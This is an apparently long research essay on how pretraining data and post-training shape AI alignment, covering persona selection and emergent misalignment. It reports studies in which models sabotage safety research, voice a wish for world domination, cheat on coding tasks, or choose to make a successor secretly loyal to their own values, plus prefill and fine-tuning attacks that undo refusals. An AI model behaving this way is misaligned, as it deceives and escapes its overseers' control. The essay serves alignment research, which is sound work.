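Lao writes about images, but the argument is stronger for text, because a newspaper report of a swindle probably contains the word "fraud" and a photograph of it doesn't. A court report describes what the defendant did and then names the offence. A language model is trained to predict that name like any other word, but predicting it well requires classifying the conduct. If the model gives "fraud" a probability of 0.2, its loss on that word is 1.6. If recognising the deception raises the probability to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.22. A classifier trained on the label "fraud" would receive much the same signal.

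Novels, reviews and advice columns also attach words such as "liar", "cruel" and "betrayed" to descriptions of people's actions. In this respect, pretraining on text is closer to CLIP's caption matching than to DINO's training on photographs alone. Captions probably helped CLIP group a photographed crash with a cartoon one, and the words "lie" and "deceive" could similarly help a language model group a forged signature with a false alibi.

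The supervision is uneven, because writers name some kinds of conduct more often than others and disagree about many of them. They also don't name every case, so a model still has to generalise from the named cases to the rest. But a base model learns its concept of harm from text that already contained many human judgements about harm, not from neutral data.

### Text by and about AI assistants

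Recent training data also contain a newer kind of supervision. People post chatbot conversations online, and developers add synthetic answers and instruction data to the pretraining mix, as Alibaba reported doing for Qwen2. These texts show a model how an assistant should behave, which is what post-training is supposed to teach.

If even 0.1% of a 5-trillion-token corpus were chat transcripts, a model would train on 5 billion tokens of them. For comparison, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) used about 4 billion tokens for the whole supervised fine-tuning stage of its models. The paper also used a keyword filter to measure how much of a standard web corpus concerns AI, and the filter flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data. That overstates the share, because the filter also looked for menacing non-human characters such as the computer HAL 9000, but it suggests that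 base models train on a lot of text about how AI systems behave.

Filtering text out of the training data is a form of supervision. C4, a widely used collection of web text, leaves out most toxic pages, and FineWeb-Edu, another common research corpus, is filtered for quality and safety. Commercial developers' filtering is harder to investigate. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that several had mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result.

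For these reasons, finding a concept or behaviour in a recent base model is weak evidence that the model learned it from ordinary human text. A refusal direction, for example, could come from characters who decline requests in novels, from copied ChatGPT answers, from instruction data, or from a filter that removed the answers of people who complied. Finding the direction with a probe doesn't show which of these sources produced it. Sycophancy is also hard to trace, since it can increase when instruction data are included in pretraining.

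The problem is most serious for refusal and the assistant character, because text written by AI assistants contains both in nearly the form that researchers look for. It is less serious for facts such as Paris being in France, which a model is unlikely to learn from chat transcripts, and for false beliefs, which it can learn about from fiction.

### Models that have never read about chatbots

Llama 1 and Pythia allow a cleaner test because their training data predate ChatGPT, but they still learned from a web that discussed AI. Language models trained only on historical text avoid that discussion. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a base model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and case law. It also describes a twin trained on modern web text with the same architecture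 and amount of computation.

Two other projects use similar cutoffs. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) trains a model with 7.24 billion parameters on 54 billion tokens. To keep modern ideas out of the instruction tuning, it restricts the answers to vocabulary from historical documents. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) similarly pretrains a model on Polish text from before 1918, and points out that such a model has no later knowledge to suppress. A modern model told to imitate a writer of 1900 still has that knowledge.

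Experiments on historical models can separate the two kinds of hidden supervision, because their training data includes judgements about poisoning, fraud and cruelty from novels and law reports but almost nothing about AI assistants. If a probe for harmful requests worked equally well on talkie and its twin, models would not need assistant text to learn that concept. If steering produced refusals only in the twin, modern text would be the likely source of the link between harmful requests and refusal. Levine and colleagues don't report such tests.

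A concept could also be weaker in talkie than in its twin because talkie is a weaker model. Talkie performs worse on standard tests, and removing questions about later events only halves the gap. Text quality is one likely reason. Levine and colleagues found that training on text transcribed by conventional scanning software gave only 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions, and that simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

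The cutoff is also imperfect. Talkie can give some details about the Second World War and the United Nations, so later documents must have passed the filter. Its chat version is less suitable for these tests than the base model because Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers during preference training, then fine-tuned it on synthetic conversations with Claude Opus 4.6.

### Stories of well-behaved and badly behaved AI

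A more direct method is to change the pretraining data and retrain the model. Tice and colleagues compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on at least 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on the same text without most of the documents about AI. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that show AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behave badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The synthetic documents included news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction.

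Each test question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can either make the successor follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The prompt tells the base model that it is an AI assistant. The score is how often the model picks the misaligned action, and choosing at random would give 50%. Tice and colleagues made synthetic documents covering situations from the questions based on articles, but made none for the questions based on textbooks.

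| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The stories of well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to situations that the stories didn't cover. The stories of badly behaved AI had a small effect that didn't carry over. The second model was trained on very little text about AI, yet it picked the aligned action 69% of the time on the article questions. It may have relied on how people describe responsible conduct in general, or on differences in how the two options were worded.

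Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, with SFT on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on 270,000 pairs of answers. The effect of the pretraining data persisted. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model pretrained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining included text about well-behaved AI. The safety examples in post-training mostly concerned toxic or dangerous requests, while the test concerned deception and the pursuit of power, so post-training aimed at the tested behaviours might have narrowed the gap more.

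After post-training, the model first trained on text about badly behaved AI made fewer misaligned choices than the model first trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a behaviour may be easier to train away if the model's earlier training data included many examples of it.

The stories didn't need to be present throughout pretraining. In one variant, Tice and colleagues added 500 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AI during a final billion tokens of training. After post-training, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on such stories from the start. We would expect a late addition to work this well if the stories mainly changed which behaviour the model predicts from an AI, using concepts it had already learned. But 500 million tokens could also be enough for the model to learn new concepts.

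The main experiments measure the models' choices, not their activations, so they can't show which of these possibilities is right. Tice and colleagues released the models, so others can train probes on them. Many of the stories about well-behaved AI describe the AI considering the bad action before rejecting it, so they may have taught the model more about misbehaviour as well as making it less likely. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, and their two-option questions are far simpler than the situations those questions describe.

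### Does removing examples remove the concept?

For broad concepts such as toxicity, the evidence suggests that removing examples from the training data makes a model's representation of the concept less distinct but doesn't eliminate it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of OLMo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of text from C4 plus varying amounts from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of the data, and the training sets ranged from 20 to 26 billion tokens.

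Their hypothesis concerned how a network fits many concepts into a limited number of dimensions. If there are more concepts than dimensions, some directions have to overlap. They measured how entangled a concept is by its largest overlap with any other:

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

$v_i$ is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1. If $E_i$ is 0.8, moving an activation one unit along the concept's direction also moves it 0.8 units along another concept's direction, forwards or backwards. In a tiny transformer with four dimensions and 12 features, Li, Chen and colleagues found that a rare feature became less entangled as they added examples of it. They expected the same for toxicity, which would let steering remove it with fewer side effects.

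Probes were trained on each attention head of two OLMo-1B models to tell toxic from harmless statements. On average, they were only about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the one trained with none. The increase was clearer among the heads with the most accurate probes, which matter most for steering. The model trained on C4 alone therefore still represented toxicity, perhaps because C4's filter missed some abuse and because polite text also discusses insults.

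The effect on behaviour was much larger. The table compares the model trained without 4chan data with the one trained with 10%. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100. Loss measures how poorly the model predicts ordinary web text, so a higher loss means more damage to its general ability.

| Treatment | Toxicity, no 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
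| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 2.73 |

The 4chan data made the untreated model more toxic but easier to correct. Strong steering gave the 4chan model the lowest toxicity score, 2.6, but also did the most damage. Weak steering is the fairer comparison, since it made the 4chan model less toxic than strong steering made the model trained without 4chan data, and did much less damage. DPO also worked better on the 4chan model, while the results of SFT hardly differed between the two. Steering became less effective when the share of 4chan data rose above 10%, but it still left less toxicity than in the model trained without 4chan data.

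This fits the idea that a model needs a clear concept of toxicity to avoid it. However, the forum posts also added more text and a conversational style, which could have helped too. Repeating the experiment with the same amount of inoffensive forum text would show how much of the gain comes from toxicity itself.

Filtering works better against specific knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 8.42% of pretraining documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filter. They tested knowledge by comparing the probabilities a model assigned to each possible answer, without showing it the list of options. The filtered models scored at chance on this test and were about as good as the unfiltered one at unrelated tasks. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning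 on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed subjects, more than ten times what earlier defences added in post-training had withstood.

Yet the filtered models could answer such questions when O'Brien and colleagues put a scientific abstract containing the answer in the prompt. Filtering had therefore kept the models from learning particular facts in pretraining, but they still had the general concepts of biology needed to understand and reason about those facts.

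O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a few documents but fails for tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with a harmful request, which don't depend on precise facts. They support this with tests of models from *Safety Pretraining*, whose developers had filtered out harmful content. Those models did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered ones.

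Precise knowledge can also survive filtering if a model can infer it from the remaining data. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with 135-million-parameter models in an artificial world of drugs and their effects. Some texts go from a drug to its effect, such as "drug B leads to heart failure", and count as safe even when the effect is harmful, because warnings about side effects are legitimate. Others go from an effect to a drug that causes it, and these count as unsafe when the effect is harmful.

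When Li, Tang and colleagues removed only the unsafe texts, the model could still combine what it had learned from the remaining ones. It had learned from the warnings that drug B causes heart failure, and from harmless cases how to go from an effect to its cause. After SFT, it refused direct requests but gave unsafe answers 30.6% of the time when an attacker supplied the first word of the answer, and 43.2% of the time after fine-tuning on harmless data. Rewriting the unsafe texts as warnings worked even less well, with rates of 43.0% and 62.0%.

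Removing every text about a harmful effect brought both rates close to zero, but also cut accuracy on legitimate questions from 73.5% to 53.9%, because the model lost useful knowledge along with the dangerous kind. Deception would be harder to filter out of real text. If a developer removed texts about confidence tricks, a model could probably still learn most of the concept from spy novels, poker manuals and stories about surprise parties.

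### Writing the verdicts into the text

Developers can mark bad examples instead of removing them. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) did this in an early experiment in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, using models with 124 million parameters trained on 3.32 billion tokens. They scored each sentence for toxicity with a classifier and put a "good" or "bad" marker before it. They then prompted the model with the "good" marker to generate text. The text had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model with ordinary pretraining.

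Marking the text throughout pretraining also worked better than adding the markers only for the last half or the last tenth. The model trained on marked text did about as well as the ordinary one on general language tasks, so it had still learned from the bad sentences. Korbak and colleagues didn't probe for toxicity, but representing it would help the model predict the markers and the text after them. The lower score therefore gives no reason to think the model had lost the concept.

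Li, Tang and colleagues instead put the safety label after the text. They divided 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu into segments of up to about 100 words, and a small safety model labelled each segment safe or unsafe. A language model with 1.7 billion parameters then learned to predict both the text and the labels, and SFT used the same format. The model thus learned to label its own writing every few sentences and to stop when it labelled a passage unsafe.

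To test the effect of including verdicts in pretraining, they compared it with a model that saw such verdicts only in SFT. The model with verdicts in both stages recognised 91.2% of unsafe answers, compared with 80.4% for the other, which had slightly fewer false alarms. Ordinary pretraining and SFT were therefore enough for the model to learn most of the distinction between safe and unsafe answers, and verdicts during pretraining improved it. The gap narrowed as model size increased, up to 4 billion parameters. Larger models may represent harm more clearly before fine-tuning, or they may learn more from the same fine-tuning examples.

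The verdicts made the model's behaviour more robust, but mainly when the developer kept some control. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the model gave unsafe answers 7% of the time if the developer mixed in about 30 of the original SFT examples and prompted it to begin with a verdict. Without these two measures, the rate was 79.5%. Even fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems without them raised the rate of unsafe answers from zero to 20.8%. Nobody can enforce these measures once the model's weights are public.

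## Does post-training select what pretraining built?

The superficial alignment hypothesis and the persona selection model both hold that post-training mostly draws on what a base model already contains. The hypothesis dates from LIMA, a 2023 project on fine-tuning language models. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) summarises it as the claim that alignment mainly changes the style of a model's output, not its core capabilities. The paper cites later findings that post-training changes a model's predictions most in the first tokens of an answer and in stylistic words. Such changes can still matter a great deal, because an answer that opens with "I'm sorry" rarely goes on to give harmful instructions, such as how to make a poison.

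The superficial alignment hypothesis concerns outputs, so it leaves open what happens inside the network. The persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues set out in February 2026, is more specific. It holds that pretraining teaches a network to write as many different characters, and that post-training narrows down which of them the Assistant is. The Assistant here is the character whose lines the network writes when it answers a user. Each training example, with a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, counts as evidence about that character $c$. We can write this as Bayes' rule:

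$$P(c \mid x, y) \;\propto\; P(c)\,P(y \mid x, c)$$

Suppose that before fine-tuning, the Assistant is competent and honest with probability 98%, careless with probability 1.9% and malicious with probability 0.1%. These three characters would add a security hole to ordinary code 1%, 30% and 90% of the time, respectively. One training example with such a hole raises the probability of malice from 0.1% to about 5%, though carelessness is still far more likely. Five examples raise it to 93%. If the user had asked for the security hole, all three characters would probably have supplied it, so the answer would be almost no evidence of which one wrote it.

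Marks and colleagues don't claim that the Assistant's character explains everything an AI system does, or that the character is the same in every conversation. They accept that post-training also teaches new skills, such as the syntax for calling software tools, and that the network sometimes stops simulating the character or simulates it badly. They use these lapses to explain mistakes that few people would make, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. These qualifications are reasonable, but they make the persona selection model hard to refute. It is easiest to test where it predicts how training on one narrow task will change behaviour elsewhere.

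### What post-training leaves in place

Marks and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders trained on a base model typically transfer well to the assistant's activations, citing three studies from 2024 and Anthropic's tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5. If post-training had rebuilt the model's concepts, these autoencoders should do badly. The transfer is imperfect, and researchers using crosscoders have found a small share of features that only chat models have. These results are good evidence that post-training doesn't build new concepts on a large scale, but they don't show whether it selects among existing concepts or rewires how they affect behaviour. A feature for deception could start to drive a new behaviour while the autoencoder reconstructed the activations as well as before.

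Research on toxicity shows more directly how a behaviour can disappear while its causes remain. Lee and colleagues found in 2024 that DPO made a language model less toxic by teaching it to bypass the components that promote toxic text. This fits selection, because training changed when the model used these components but left them in place. It also suggests that a little further training could bring the behaviour back.

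### Emergent misalignment

The most discussed evidence for selection is a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security vulnerability and didn't mention it. The fine-tuned model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about things unrelated to code. This spread from a narrow task to broad misbehaviour is called emergent misalignment.

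The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight selected questions, but 6% on a set of 48 that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. If fine-tuning worked exactly like the Bayesian example, training on thousands of insecure answers should have made malice nearly certain. The persona selection model allows for a mixture of characters after training, but it doesn't predict how large the malicious share will be.

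The control experiment matters more than the rate of misalignment because it shows that the code alone can't explain the misalignment. When Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the model on nearly the same vulnerable code, but with prompts that asked for it as teaching material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The persona selection model explains the difference well, since giving a teacher an insecure example doesn't suggest bad character. Developers now use the same idea as a safeguard called inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt explicitly asks for the unwanted behaviour.

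This control doesn't always give such a clear result. When Nadaf repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a smaller model, insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. Inoculation may also hide some misalignment. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes experiments by Dubiński and colleagues in which inoculated models passed general tests but still misbehaved on prompts that resembled their training data.

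One could object that the persona selection model explains the malice only in hindsight. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so if the fine-tuned model had merely become careless, that would have seemed to confirm the theory too. Part of the answer is that the theory predicts a rise in malice, and malice can become much more likely while remaining less likely than carelessness, as it does after one example in the calculation above. The objection is also weaker for other experiments. Marks and colleagues describe a model that Betley and colleagues trained to use archaic names for birds. It then answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, and stated that the United States has 38 states. Archaic bird names have nothing to do with harm, but they are good evidence that a writer lived in that century.

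Marks and colleagues recount Anthropic's finding that training Claude to cheat on programming tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. When Anthropic explicitly asked for the cheating during training, Claude no longer expressed that desire. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that, in the same line of research, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained the model on documents that broke the conceptual link between this kind of cheating and bad behaviour, and the broader misalignment did not appear. This result is some of the best evidence for the persona selection model, because the documents change what cheating implies about a character.

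### The toxic persona feature

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They first showed that the effect doesn't depend on code by fine-tuning the model on incorrect advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. The model became broadly misaligned each time. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad advice about cars suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct advice in the same fields didn't cause misalignment.

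Reinforcement learning also produced emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers, and its written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona. A reward is only a number, so it contains much less information than the example answers used in fine-tuning, which might carry many hints about the kind of writer who produced them. Wang and colleagues therefore take the result as a sign that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

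To find that representation, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on activations from a sample of GPT-4o's pretraining text. They ranked the features by how much more active they became after fine-tuning on bad data, then steered the model with the top 1,000. For ten of these features, adding them made the original model misaligned, and subtracting them made the fine-tuned models less misaligned.

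The most powerful of the ten features, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. It also responds to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) in which the user asks the model to play a character. In the main experiments, its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others. Six of the other nine features relate to sarcasm or satire, which suggests that some misaligned answers resemble a parody of bad advice more than a plan to do harm. Steering with the toxic persona feature also produced a comically evil style.

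Subtracting the feature changed the behaviour of models that had become misaligned through training, which is stronger evidence than a probe or ordinary steering could provide. It comes close to the third grade of evidence, that the model uses the concept unprompted. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar pattern in four open models. Fine-tuning strengthened features for deception, manipulation, sarcasm and jailbreak characters, and steering single features made aligned models misaligned up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

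Such features can also give early warning. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect training data in different proportions. With only 5% incorrect data, the toxic persona feature became more active, although the model still showed no misalignment on their test. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% incorrect data for health advice and 75% for code. Chen and colleagues similarly proposed flagging suspicious datasets before training by projecting the data onto persona vectors, directions that researchers have also extracted from base models early in pretraining. *Knowingly Wrong* reports that Chen and colleagues found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moved a model along a trait's vector and how strongly the model then showed the trait. They also found that training on mathematics problems with invalid solutions moved models towards malice, a risk few people would notice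 by reading the data.

### Is it only the loss of earlier alignment?

A simpler explanation is that narrow fine-tuning damages what alignment training added, so the model reverts to its base version. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) compared three versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the instruct model and a model fine-tuned on insecure code. The base and insecure-code models gave similarly high probabilities to an answer that expressed a wish to kill dangerous humans, while the instruct model gave it a much lower probability. After "I wish I could", the instruct model favoured words such as "help", while the other two spread probability over a wider range of words, including "control" and "erase".

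These results are consistent with erosion, but they don't show that the misaligned model has become like the base model in general. Two models can give a sentence similar probabilities for different reasons. A base model may predict it as a line from a story, while a misaligned assistant writes it as its own answer.

Giordani also compared the training signals from insecure code and from the same code with an educational prompt, and found that they often pointed in unrelated or opposite directions. Nadaf measured how strongly the first training step on each dataset pushes a model towards misaligned answers on unrelated questions. Insecure code had the stronger effect, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect the two datasets shared. The training signals may therefore differ in many ways that have little to do with broad misalignment.

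Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, tested erosion and persona selection on the same models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure or secure code, either by updating all the weights or by using LoRA, which updates only small added matrices whose rank limits how complex the change can be. They then measured how far each model's activations had moved back towards the base model, and how far they had moved towards a persona direction computed from the difference between misaligned and aligned answers. The table shows the results for the instruct model, with cosines in the last two columns.

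| Training | Broadly misaligned answers | Towards the base model | Towards the persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, LoRA | 3.4% | 0.75 to 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Secure code, LoRA | about 0.1% | 0.75 to 0.80 | about 0 |
| Insecure code, all weights | 0.3% | 0.75 to 0.80 | −0.07 |
| Secure code, all weights | about 0.2% | 0.75 to 0.80 | −0.07 |

All four models moved back towards the base model by about the same amount, but only one became broadly misaligned, and it was the only one that moved towards the persona. Erosion as measured here therefore can't be the whole cause. But the cosine between that model's movement and the persona direction was only 0.11, so the direction accounts for about 1% of the movement's squared length. Drake and Eberstadt also computed the persona direction from models trained with LoRA on insecure code, which makes it more likely to appear in that row.

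Base models provide another test, because they have no assistant training to lose. After LoRA fine-tuning on insecure code, the base version of Qwen2.5-32B gave misaligned answers 1.8% of the time, which is low but clearly above the rate after secure code. Wang and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned after training on bad advice as the ordinary version. Erosion of assistant training also can't explain why a model trained on old bird names answers as if it were the 19th century, since base models don't do that by default.

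Erosion explains some results that the toxic persona feature does not. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some features weaken during harmful fine-tuning. Strengthening them again makes the model behave better, but many of them have little power to make a healthy model misbehave. They seem to protect against misalignment, whereas the persona features produce it. Vetter and colleagues also found that harmful fine-tuning weakened features for safety and for being an assistant. Harmful fine-tuning therefore seems to both weaken protective features and strengthen persona features. A single direction from the base model to the instruct model is too crude to capture the loss of particular protective features.

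### The rebound account

A related account starts from how easily fine-tuning reverses alignment. Ji and colleagues argued in 2025 that fine-tuned models tend to return towards their pretrained distribution. Huang and colleagues developed a mathematical theory of this "rebound" in 2026. Let $a$ be the probability that a model gives an aligned answer. Let $C_+$ and $C_-$ measure how concentrated its next-word probabilities are within aligned and misaligned answers, as sums of squared probabilities. In the simplest case, the model's own state contributes this force to further training:

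$$F_{\text{rebound}} = -a\,C_+ + (1-a)\,C_-$$

If a model is aligned 90% of the time, with $C_+ = 0.5$ and $C_- = 0.2$, the force is −0.43, which pulls the model away from alignment. If it is instead misaligned 90% of the time, with $C_+ = 0.2$ and $C_- = 0.5$, the force is +0.43 and pulls it back towards alignment. A second force, from the training data, can strengthen or overcome this pull. The formula has no term for the pretrained model, so it explains why extreme states are easy to reverse but not why the model would return to its pretrained state in particular.

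Huang and colleagues tested the theory on base models after teaching them basic instruction following. They trained the models towards safe or misaligned behaviour, then in the opposite direction. In both cases the models quickly returned to their original behaviour, however long the first stage had lasted. The rebound was also stronger after training on narrow data, as the theory predicts. They couldn't measure the two forces directly in models of this size, so the experiments show only that the models' behaviour fits the theory.

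The rebound account explains the speed of recovery better than erosion does. Wang and colleagues found that 35 steps of training on secure code almost entirely removed the misalignment that insecure code had caused in GPT-4o. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned. If insecure code had destroyed a skill, restoring it should take longer, and health advice shouldn't do much to repair the damage. But persona selection also explains the speed, because good advice in any field is evidence of a decent character.

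Earlier training also continues to affect a model after its behaviour has recovered. Huang and colleagues took models whose behaviour had returned to its starting level and trained them again on the first dataset. The longer the original training had lasted, the faster the models relearned. A model that seems to have recovered from emergent misalignment could therefore relapse after a few steps of harmful training. Neither a return to the base model nor a simple change of character would explain such fast relearning, unless the change of character left a trace that ordinary tests miss.

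### Misalignment without a villain

Some researchers doubt that characters are needed to explain emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect spreads according to how similar a new prompt is to the training data. They used activations recorded before fine-tuning to measure how far each of 822 prompts lay from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more malicious answers. The average rank correlation between distance and malice was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure overstates how well distance predicts malice for single prompts, because they averaged groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer.

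Misalignment depended on the format of the data as well as its content. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice. On average, the code format produced about half as much misalignment as the advice format with the same content. This fits an explanation based on similarity, because the test questions look more like requests for advice than programming tasks. A theory based on character would have to explain why the same bad advice reveals less about the adviser when written as code.

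Li and colleagues also challenge the idea of one misaligned persona. In Olmo-3.1-32B, an open instruct model, the misalignment directions from bad medical and financial advice had an average cosine of 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned. However, Wang and colleagues' toxic persona feature was active in all their misaligned versions of GPT-4o, including those trained on code, so the overlap may depend on the model or on how researchers extract the direction. Multiple misaligned personas would also be consistent with persona selection, since a model could represent a careless doctor and a saboteur differently.

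The third piece of evidence against the persona explanation is that models instructed to play an evil character show no link between distance and malice. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't seem to switch a model completely to an evil character. Marks and colleagues don't claim that it does, because in their account the Assistant can vary with context. But if any pattern of variation counts as a change of character, their theory predicts little about where misbehaviour will appear. The distance measure does predict where it will appear, but doesn't explain why bad medical advice should lead to malice about other subjects rather than incompetence.

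*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* shows that similarity alone can cause a narrower kind of harm. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four instruct models on harmless examples in which sex matters, such as choosing animals for breeding, then asked them about people, for example in the workplace. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. On the questions used to test emergent misalignment, it stayed at or below 2%. Nothing in the training data suggested a bad character, and the misbehaviour stayed close to the trained topic. The models seem to have applied a response that suited the training examples to other questions with similar internal representations. Persona selection is most useful for explaining misalignment that spreads much further.

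### Does preventing the persona prevent the misalignment?

If fine-tuning causes misalignment by strengthening an existing persona, blocking that persona during training should prevent the misalignment. Nadaf tested this with a set of directions taken from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's activations before any harmful training. Nadaf ran the same answer through the model twice, once after a description of a reckless speaker and once after a description of a cautious one. Because the answer was identical, the difference in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking.

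Removing these persona directions throughout fine-tuning lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the persona directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. But removing the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so misalignment may have fallen partly because the training didn't work.

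Drake and Eberstadt found that a similar intervention can backfire. When they steered a model away from the persona while training all its weights on bad medical advice, the misalignment rate rose from about 24% to about 50%. They suggest that the persona is one part of a solution spread across the network. The model may also have learned to compensate for the steering by moving further towards the persona, and this compensation would have remained after the steering stopped. Chen and colleagues' method fits this explanation, because it steers towards the unwanted trait during training, which removes the pressure on the model to learn it.

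Neither experiment settles whether the persona came from pretraining. Nadaf's directions came from an instruct model. Drake and Eberstadt could read their persona direction in the base model's activations, with an AUC of about 0.89, but modern pretraining data may already include text written by aligned assistants. Tice and colleagues varied the pretraining data, and all four of their models became misaligned after each of three kinds of harmful fine-tuning. These included a model whose pretraining data contained many stories about well-behaved AI and one that had seen little text about AI. If these models drew on characters from pretraining, human villains must have been enough to produce the misalignment.

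### What the tools can see

Selection may look more common than it is because researchers can detect reused features more easily than new ones, a problem Marks and colleagues acknowledge. Features from pretraining often match concepts that people can name, such as sarcasm or deceit. A feature that a model builds during post-training may not match any familiar concept, so researchers may discard it as uninterpretable.

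The search for the toxic persona feature has this limitation. Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on pretraining text because they expected the important representations to form during pretraining. Its dictionary could therefore describe a new feature only as a mixture of old ones, or leave it in the reconstruction error. They showed that old features can control much of the misalignment, but they did not rule out that fine-tuning also added something new. A stricter test would be to train a crosscoder on the original and misaligned models, remove every shared persona feature from the misaligned model, and measure the remaining misalignment. Wang and colleagues suggest using crosscoders for longer training, in which they expect a model's representations to change more.

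### New goals from old concepts

A model could also reuse all its old concepts and still acquire a new goal. Marks and colleagues imagine two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Suppose developers train a model to answer questions well but deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a version of Alice who lies. Or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would honestly say that he doesn't know, so a probe for dishonest characters might find nothing, even though the system as a whole would be withholding information. A system trained to keep users engaged could similarly learn to switch between characters until one held the user's attention, although none of the characters had that aim.

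Some evidence suggests that post-training also affects what a model writes outside the Assistant's turns. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was flipping a coin. If it landed heads, the user would give Claude a simple probability problem, and if it landed tails, the user would ask for help poisoning a city's water. Asked to continue the message, the model gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Across many versions of the test, it favoured the outcome that led to its preferred task, while its base model usually gave each outcome about 50%.

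The coin belongs to the user, so a faithful simulation of the scene should leave the odds even. The uneven odds could mean that the network itself has acquired the Assistant's preferences, that the Assistant's traits have spread to everything the network writes, or that the network has learned to predict stories that turn out as the Assistant prefers. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but it is evidence against the view that post-training changes only which character speaks. Marks and colleagues accept that a purely predictive view of assistants is too strong.

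### Small datasets and large changes

A few hundred safety examples can greatly reduce harmful answers, and fewer than 200 examples of secure code were enough to reverse emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. People often cite these small numbers as evidence for selection, but how much training changes the network also depends on the size of the updates, the number of passes through the data and which weights are trainable.

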